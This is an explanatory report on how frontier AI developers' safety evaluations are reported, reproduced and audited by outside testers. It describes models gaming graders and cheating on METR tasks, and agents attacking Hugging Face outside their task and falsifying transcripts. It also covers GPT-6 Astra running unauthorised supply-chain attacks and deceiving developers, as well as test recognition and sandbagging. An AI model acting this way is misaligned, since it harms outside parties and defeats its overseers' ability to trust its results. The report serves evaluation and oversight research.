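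The institute ranked OpenAI first in this area because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The grades therefore reflect the testing as well as the reporting, but the experts had to judge the testing from documents and the companies' own answers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C+ or gave very different grades that averaged to one.

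Reports on open-weight models can be even less informative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related keywords in model cards and found that the counts depended more on a model's developer than on its popularity. In the safety sections, developers often warned that a model might produce harmful content but described no tests or failures. Keyword counts are a crude measure, since a model card stating that no safety testing was done would also contain the keywords.

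### What a reader needs to check a claim

If a developer reports that its model scored 55% on a biology test and is therefore below the threshold, a reader needs at least eight pieces of information to check that claim.

Readers of a test report need to know the risk model behind the test. A score that is reassuring about novices may not be reassuring about trained biologists, who need help with different steps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore recommends that developers be more specific about which attackers a test represents. Readers also need to know which version of the model was tested, because developers often test early versions that may be weaker than the one they release. The Future of Life Institute's company-by-company table, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), notes that Anthropic ran its final tests of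 Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, and that Anthropic did no tests for chemical risks.

The developer should describe its elicitation and state how many attempts the model had at each question. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Someone who can recognise the right answer would therefore get much more help from the model than its 30% score suggests, while a novice who can't would benefit less from the extra attempts.

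A score also needs a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison probably favored the model.

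The margin of error matters most for short tests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answers about half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Its true ability could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, a range that might include the threshold.

Readers also need to know what result would have crossed the threshold, and whether the developer decided this before the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill and requires more testing.

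Without such a rule, a developer can choose its interpretation after seeing the results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers at Amazon tested for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found expert-level instructions in all four areas, but a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological one. A developer could use the first finding to argue that a model was dangerous in all four areas, or the second to argue that it was dangerous in only one.

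The last item is a list of tests the developer ran but left out of its report. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers such a list, so a report could get full marks while omitting the developer's most worrying result. The public register of planned tests described earlier would let readers identify these omissions.

If outsiders did the testing, readers should also know who they were. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model.

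### The biology tests in OpenAI's o3 report

In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. Between them, Reed and colleagues and Stein-Perlman checked most of the items on the list for this report.

| What a reader needs | Status in the o3 report | Details |
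|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Summarised | Names novices and known biological threats, but doesn't explain how test scores translate into help for novices |
| Elicitation | Summarised at most | No full description |
| Human baseline | Given | Includes human scores for the virology test |
| Uncertainty | Missing for the virology test | No labelled margin of error |
| Result that would have crossed the threshold | Missing | No concrete result that would have changed the conclusion |
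| Tests run but omitted | Impossible to check | A reader can't confirm from the report alone that it is complete |

The missing threshold result matters most because o3 did well on the four tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving that OpenAI reported. Its score on one was so high that OpenAI said the test was becoming too easy to measure further progress, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* concludes that these results seem to suggest dangerous capabilities and certainly don't rule them out. OpenAI may have had a good reason to disagree, for example that answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory, but readers can't tell what result would have crossed the threshold.

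The virology test also shows that a test's format can obscure differences between models. OpenAI's version asked the model to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44%, about a quarter higher than o1's 35%. The easier format may have been unable to detect the improvement. OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

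Newer reports have some of the same problems. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI published its own evaluation. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and Anthropic's capability tests relied heavily on internal methods, so outsiders couldn't repeat them. The paper doesn't score the documents against fixed criteria, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic disclosed more about Mythos Preview than OpenAI did about o3.

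### Poor reporting and poor testing

A developer can get a good score for reporting even if its testing is bad. Suppose one developer gives its model an easy multiple-choice test, allows one attempt per question, and publishes every detail. Another spends three months testing its model with expert virologists and publishes one sentence about the results. The first developer would score far higher on STREAM, although the second would know much more about its model.

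The first developer's report is still more useful, because outsiders can see that the test was weak and ignore the reassuring result. They can't tell from the second developer's sentence whether it did excellent work or almost none. A regulator should therefore ask for more information when a reporting score is low, and still read the details when it is high.

McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. Its criteria don't include reporting a test's miss rate, for example. Stelling and colleagues' scoring of frameworks has a similar problem, because a company can score well for defining a threshold even if it is much too high.

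*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to bring published test results together, warns that developers could also exploit the confusion by presenting complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. This would become more tempting if regulators or customers started to reward high scores. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent box-ticking by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. A developer would have to lie to get credit for a review that never happened, but it could still truthfully get credit for a careful review of an irrelevant test.

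### Details that are too dangerous to publish

Developers can reply that they leave out some details because publishing them would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold complete test transcripts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that transcripts could reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues also accept the argument. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for withholding a sensitive detail if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as AISI, that confirms the relevant facts.

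However, the argument covers only a few of the items on the list. The model version, the number of attempts, the human baseline and the margin of error contain no information about how to make a weapon. A threshold score adds little, since the developer usually publishes the model's actual score.

A developer may have to keep its exact elicitation prompts secret, but it could still publish how many hours its testers spent, whether they trained the model further, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It could publish an example question with the pathogen's name and other sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. It could also list the omitted tests, giving each one's general subject but not its contents.

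There are two other reasons to doubt that the danger of publishing details explains most of the gaps. While drafting STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that biosecurity experts and company staff considered sensitive, so the final list already allows for much of this concern. At least one of the three developers also at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, apparently without considering it too dangerous to do so. Some tests are more sensitive than others, but it is hard to see why a margin of error would be safe to publish for one virology test and not for another.

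Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight developers, found that the methods and results of many biological tests were very opaque, and suggested concern about dangerous information as a possible reason. Commercial secrecy and haste may also explain some omissions. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers often write these reports under intense time pressure, and Reed and colleagues think developers may not have thought of including some of the missing items.

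Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when a detail is too dangerous to share even with a confidential reviewer, the developer should have to weaken its claim. The developer could still mention the test as background, but couldn't use it to argue that the model was below a threshold or safe to release. The proposed rule covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that has no authority over system cards, but a regulator could apply the same rule to the reports it receives.

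## Repeating the developer's tests

A regulator that doubts a developer's report can ask for a repeat test. Using the developer's method shows whether the developer applied it properly, and using a different method shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of test. Either way, the two scores may differ even if nobody made a mistake, so the testers need to know which conditions were the same in both tests.

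### Conditions that have to match

The developer and the outside tester need to test the same version of the model, because developers often change a model without changing its name. The Last Ones, an AISI test, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* for the later version. If Anthropic had tested the early version and an outsider the later one, the outsider would have found twice the success rate, and both results could have been correct.

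Ten attempts are also too few to show that the later version was better. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results are nevertheless consistent with Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public.

Model versions can change in a developer's own tables too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a warning that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. To repeat the comparison, an outsider needs to know which version of each model OpenAI used.

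The testers must also agree on whether to test with the safeguards on. A test with safeguards off measures what the model could do for somebody who got past them or stole the model, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary customer could get. A developer's result with safeguards on can therefore differ from an outsider's result with them off without contradicting it.

A time limit can change a test's result. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A second tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least six failures for the older model, and might have concluded that only the newer one was dangerous.

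The testers' own time also matters. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws. After more analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A tester who had stopped early would have reported that the flaws were harmless, although this was a test of a product's security rather than of a dangerous capability.

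### Three scores for one model

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of software tasks to 228, including 31 that would take people eight hours or more.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. METR's estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

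| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester excludes the five cheating attempts. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

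None of the three rules is always right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The best rule also depends on the risk. A model that breaks into the marking system has shown some hacking ability, which matters for a cyber threshold, but it hasn't shown that it can do the software project it was given.

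The choice also affected how the model ranked against competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of Opus.

METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, so its conclusion was not a fully independent check on OpenAI's testing.

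OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR said that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Levels of access

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's unedited chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Other testers have received less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access, so that developers, testers and regulators can say precisely what a tester had.

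| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training, and switch filters on or off | System prompt, information about safeguards, and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on the tester's data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also a detailed account of its test methods | At least 20 working days |
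| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal calculations | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a release decision depends on the result. The levels are the authors' interpretation of the "appropriate" access called for in the EU code of practice, which doesn't define the term.

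Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Suppose a model gives a certain short, harmful answer 1% of the time. A tester who can only ask questions has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer in 100 attempts, while one who can read the model's probabilities can find the 1% directly. Retraining can also bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't normally use.

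According to the paper, published in January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried AL3 methods on a closed commercial model. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can mostly run tests they already have. They can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, and extensive access to documents helps little if testers don't have time to read them.

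A regulator should therefore ask what access level the outside testers had and how many days they tested. A clean result from a week at AL1 is much weaker evidence than one from a month at AL2. But a longer test isn't always better before a release, because the developer may keep changing the model while the outsiders test it.

### The security cost of access

Developers have reason to be cautious about the higher levels of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), presents an Access–Risk Matrix. The matrix rates the severity of seven security risks for each type of access an evaluator may have, such as asking questions, reading the model's internals or seeing its training data. Developers and evaluators can use these ratings to choose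 precautions.

Four of the risks are attacks on the model: stealing it, learning enough about its development to build a similar one, tampering with it, and getting past its safeguards. The others are accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test should have ended.

Even question-and-answer access carries some risk, because someone could collect enough answers to train a rival model to imitate the original. A person who can change the model could do more damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw that would affect later users if the altered copy went into service. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend precautions that fit each test, rather than a simple division between safe and dangerous access.

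The clearest example of the danger is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and somebody put the complete model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of the other examples in the RUSI paper did not involve outside evaluators, and some of the threats are still theoretical. The paper's ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts rather than counts of incidents. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. The paper leaves out government regulators, so it doesn't settle how much access the European Commission or AISI should have.

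Good security can make a test harder to repeat. Hurel and colleagues want each tester's access to end on a fixed date, but a later tester needs the same version of the model, perhaps after the developer has replaced it. A developer could meet both needs by keeping a secure copy of each version it tested and giving every new tester a temporary account.

### Different tests of Astra's hacking ability

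In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI based the rating on its own investigation, in which the model broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. The model also combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

Zero Energy tested similar skills on a simulated Windows network of a small research company. AISI gave the models a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research section, and AISI had not planted any route for them to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

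This supports OpenAI's rating better than a rerun of OpenAI's own test would, because the two tests are unlikely to share the same faults. A third result comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes large improvements on Irregular's easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on its "Elite" ones. All three results can be right, since they cover different tasks.

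Zero Energy also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they started closer to their goal than AISI intended. There was no security team to stop them, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. These conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because more computing power or human help could improve them.

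If OpenAI had repeated the test on the same network, it would probably have got the same flattering result, and the matching results would have hidden the fault. Testers may often be tempted to reuse a test because a new one can take so long to build. AISI had spent five months building the network, while 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost, used only about $2,000 of computing.

### Opposite results on staying within bounds

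OpenAI and AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems without permission. OpenAI's system card presents Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that Astra was more likely to carry out a supply-chain attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model goes out of bounds when a task is difficult or impossible | 48.2% | 0.0% |
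| OpenAI: serious warnings in a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: model completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

The first row comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the second from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and the third from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It found no completed attacks by the older GPT-5.5.

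Part of the difference may be due to ability. AISI's figures count only completed attacks, so a model that often tried and failed would still score low. If Sol attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those, it would score 6%. A more skilful model that tried equally often could score almost 30%. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised activities more often in general, including creating fake identities to deceive developers, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

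The tests also put the models under different kinds of pressure. Perhaps few of OpenAI's 54,218 internal tasks gave a model any reason to attack anyone. In AISI's test, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something unusual.

The Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents went far beyond their task and broke into another company, led to OpenAI's first test. If a developer trains a model on situations that resemble a test, a perfect score shows mainly that the model learned to handle those situations. OpenAI revised its system card six days after publication to clarify how the first test relates to Astra's training. It also added that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

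Scoring is also difficult. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A tester who counted the reply as permission would report fewer unauthorised attacks. AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

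Both organisations' results could be correct, because Astra may behave better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tasks and worse in the situation AISI created. A regulator should accept OpenAI's claim for the settings it tested, but not as a general statement about the model.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o. Each company relaxed some external safeguards for the other. Most of the tests examined the models' behavior rather than their dangerous capabilities.

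Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved at least as well as Anthropic's Claude models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

The second result depends on the scoring. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong. It got 10% of all the questions wrong, but a third of the ones it answered. This model might suit someone worried about false information but not someone who needs answers.

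A competitor has the expertise to test a model well and a commercial reason to look for its faults. But it may go easy on a rival that is testing its models in return. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons. The exercise covered models that were already public, so it couldn't affect the decisions to release them.

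### When a model recognises the test

Two independent testers can get the same misleading result if they use similar tests. A model may detect signs of a test, such as an unrealistically small company network, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging.

In the earlier example, where 20% of models are dangerous and a test misses 30% of those, one reassuring result leaves about a 7% chance that the model is dangerous. A second reassuring result reduces the chance to 2.4% if the second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. But if a fifth of the dangerous models recognise both tests and hide their ability, and each test still misses 30% of dangerous models overall, the second result only reduces the chance to 5.6%.

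Models clearly notice when they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses when the model was set to reason at length. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour because of it. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra could underperform without detection when the company pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra is able to do so, but not that it does so unprompted.

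This makes good behaviour harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR warned that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. Astra's 0.0% score in OpenAI's test could mean that the model had improved, or that it recognised the trap.

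Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would in ordinary use. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low. AISI named this as the main limitation of the test. A model may also mistake real people for part of a simulation. According to AISI's technical paper on its July incident, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

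More tests of the same kind won't show whether a model is hiding ability. Testers can make some tasks look more like ordinary work and check whether the scores change. With AL2 access, they can retrain the model to do its best and see whether hidden ability appears. To check their own methods, they can have one team build a model that underperforms on purpose and another team try to detect it. The AI Security Institute has evaluated ten detection methods this way. Reports of what the model does after release also help, because they don't depend on tests.

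### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into 12 of 40 systems, and an outside tester reports 26. The easiest check is for each side to score the other's transcripts. If they give the same attempts different scores, they disagree about how to score them. METR's three estimates could have led two testers to disagree in this way.

If they agree on the scoring, the regulator can ask for the model version and settings from each side's records and then have both methods run on both versions. In this invented case, the results might be:

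| Number of systems broken into | Version the developer tested | Version the outsider tested |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's method | 12 | 13 |
| Outsider's method | 25 | 26 |

Changing the method adds 13 successes, while changing the version adds one, which could easily be chance. The difference in method therefore accounts for almost all of the disagreement. If the developer's method had found 25 on the second version and the outsider's method had found 13 on the first, the change of version would have been the cause. Testers would then need to find out what the developer had changed between the two versions, and whether it had told the regulator.

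If nobody can reproduce the original 12 with the same version, method and settings, the likely explanation is an error. Somebody then has to check the transcripts and settings for faults, such as a crashed tool. Such faults are ordinary. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the tests wrongly. A regulator should suspect the developer of dishonesty only if the records show that the developer knew about the fault or left out better evidence it had.

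When the scores differ because of the method, the regulator still has to choose one. For a dangerous capability, it should generally use the higher score, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. It should reject a success that depended on cheating or on an advantage no attacker would have. For behaviour, the regulator should give most weight to the test closest to how people will use the model.

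These checks require the developer to keep old versions and complete records, and to let the second tester send its findings to the regulator without the developer's approval. Of the regulators described earlier, only the European Commission can itself order a new test.

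## Reviews and proofs that keep the evidence confidential

Some evidence about dangerous models is too sensitive to publish. A developer or government can let trusted reviewers read the evidence and report what they think. It can also use cryptography and special hardware to let outsiders check particular facts about evidence they never see. Reviewers can judge whether an argument makes sense, but everyone else has to trust them. With the technical methods, outsiders don't have to trust others as much, but they can only check much narrower questions.

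### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, does something its developer doesn't want that helps cause a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide a flaw in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent testing group.

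According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the full report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's behaviour tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for autonomy. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.

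One checklist item was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. A developer that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may only teach it to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

Readers of the published report could not have prompted this correction, because they didn't know what Anthropic had assumed. But Anthropic found the evidence itself, and if it had repeated its first answer, METR would have had few ways to discover the mistake. METR tried to reduce this dependence by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. The only interview it completed before publication revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one employee in ten knew of a problem, interviewing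 one at random would have a 10% chance of reaching somebody who knew, and interviewing ten would have a 65% chance.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so a dangerous motive would probably show. METR replied that hiding a motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training to leave certain thoughts unwritten, or to recognise a test without reasoning about it. Either would make Anthropic's behaviour tests weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

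An earlier draft of the review listed six significant disagreements and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR still considered the risk low, based on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models, so its conclusion wouldn't apply to a much more capable model.

Anthropic had the right to check METR's text before publication, but made no changes. METR couldn't publish the answers to its checklist, but it could give its opinion of Anthropic's redactions. It reported that they were small, reasonable and marked in the text, and that only those about training compute and differences between models mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore knew where evidence was missing and that someone outside the company had seen it.

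The arrangement continued in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision Anthropic shared on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating AI research. In both cases, METR expected Anthropic's public version to match the revised one in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised another review if an important change affected its opinions.

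### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's other major inside review concerned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. After the attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

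Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They also found a way to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsifications, all of them small.

OpenAI set or agreed most of the limits on the investigation.

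| Subject | What the investigators had | What they couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | What agents did in earlier incidents, or when they later broke into OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | Whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had led to it, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work |
| The main model | Transcripts only | Whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances |
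| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well |
| Publication | A public report, from which OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Readers can't see the redacted details |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was longer, but almost all the transcripts they read came from those days.

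The investigators were supposed to stay for two days. During their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can show how agents attacked, but not what share of all agents took part. After the investigators noted that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

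The three investigators couldn't read so much material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A future investigation could use another developer's model for part of the analysis, if the company under investigation allowed that model to read its transcripts.

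In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators again. The same reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice for more evidence. The published findings were very embarrassing for OpenAI, so its control over the text didn't prevent serious criticism. Its control over the scope may have mattered more, since the investigators could not determine whether the company's safeguards or its response to the incident were adequate.

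### What an assurance level can support

Because reviews differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The three access levels described earlier cover only what a tester can see and do. An assurance level also depends on how much of the company the auditor examines and how many of its statements the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit could support | Feasible in January 2026? |
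|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A conclusion about a particular system, if the company's information is true | Yes, it matched the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | A broader conclusion about risks across the company | A goal for the leading developers in the near future |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | A firmer conclusion about the company's systems and decisions | No |
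| AAL-4 | Has enough evidence to detect serious deception | A conclusion that the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

METR's review of the pilot sabotage report has no official level but seems closest to AAL-1. METR saw confidential documents but relied on Anthropic for several important facts, including the estimates of training compute. The Hugging Face investigation examined one incident in much more depth and the rest of the company hardly at all, so a single grade would describe it poorly, and readers would still need to know its scope.

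A regulator could use the levels to decide which claims to accept. An AAL-1 audit could support the claim that a model scored below a threshold in the tests the auditor saw, but not the claim that the company isn't using a more dangerous model internally, because the company might not have told the auditor about one.

A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since a thorough audit might find it is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, METR's conclusion about Claude Opus 4 could lapse when Anthropic starts using a model that can work reliably for many hours. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now all assess developers and could benefit from more demand for audits, but the authors also have relevant experience.

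### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have since started doing so, on different terms.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

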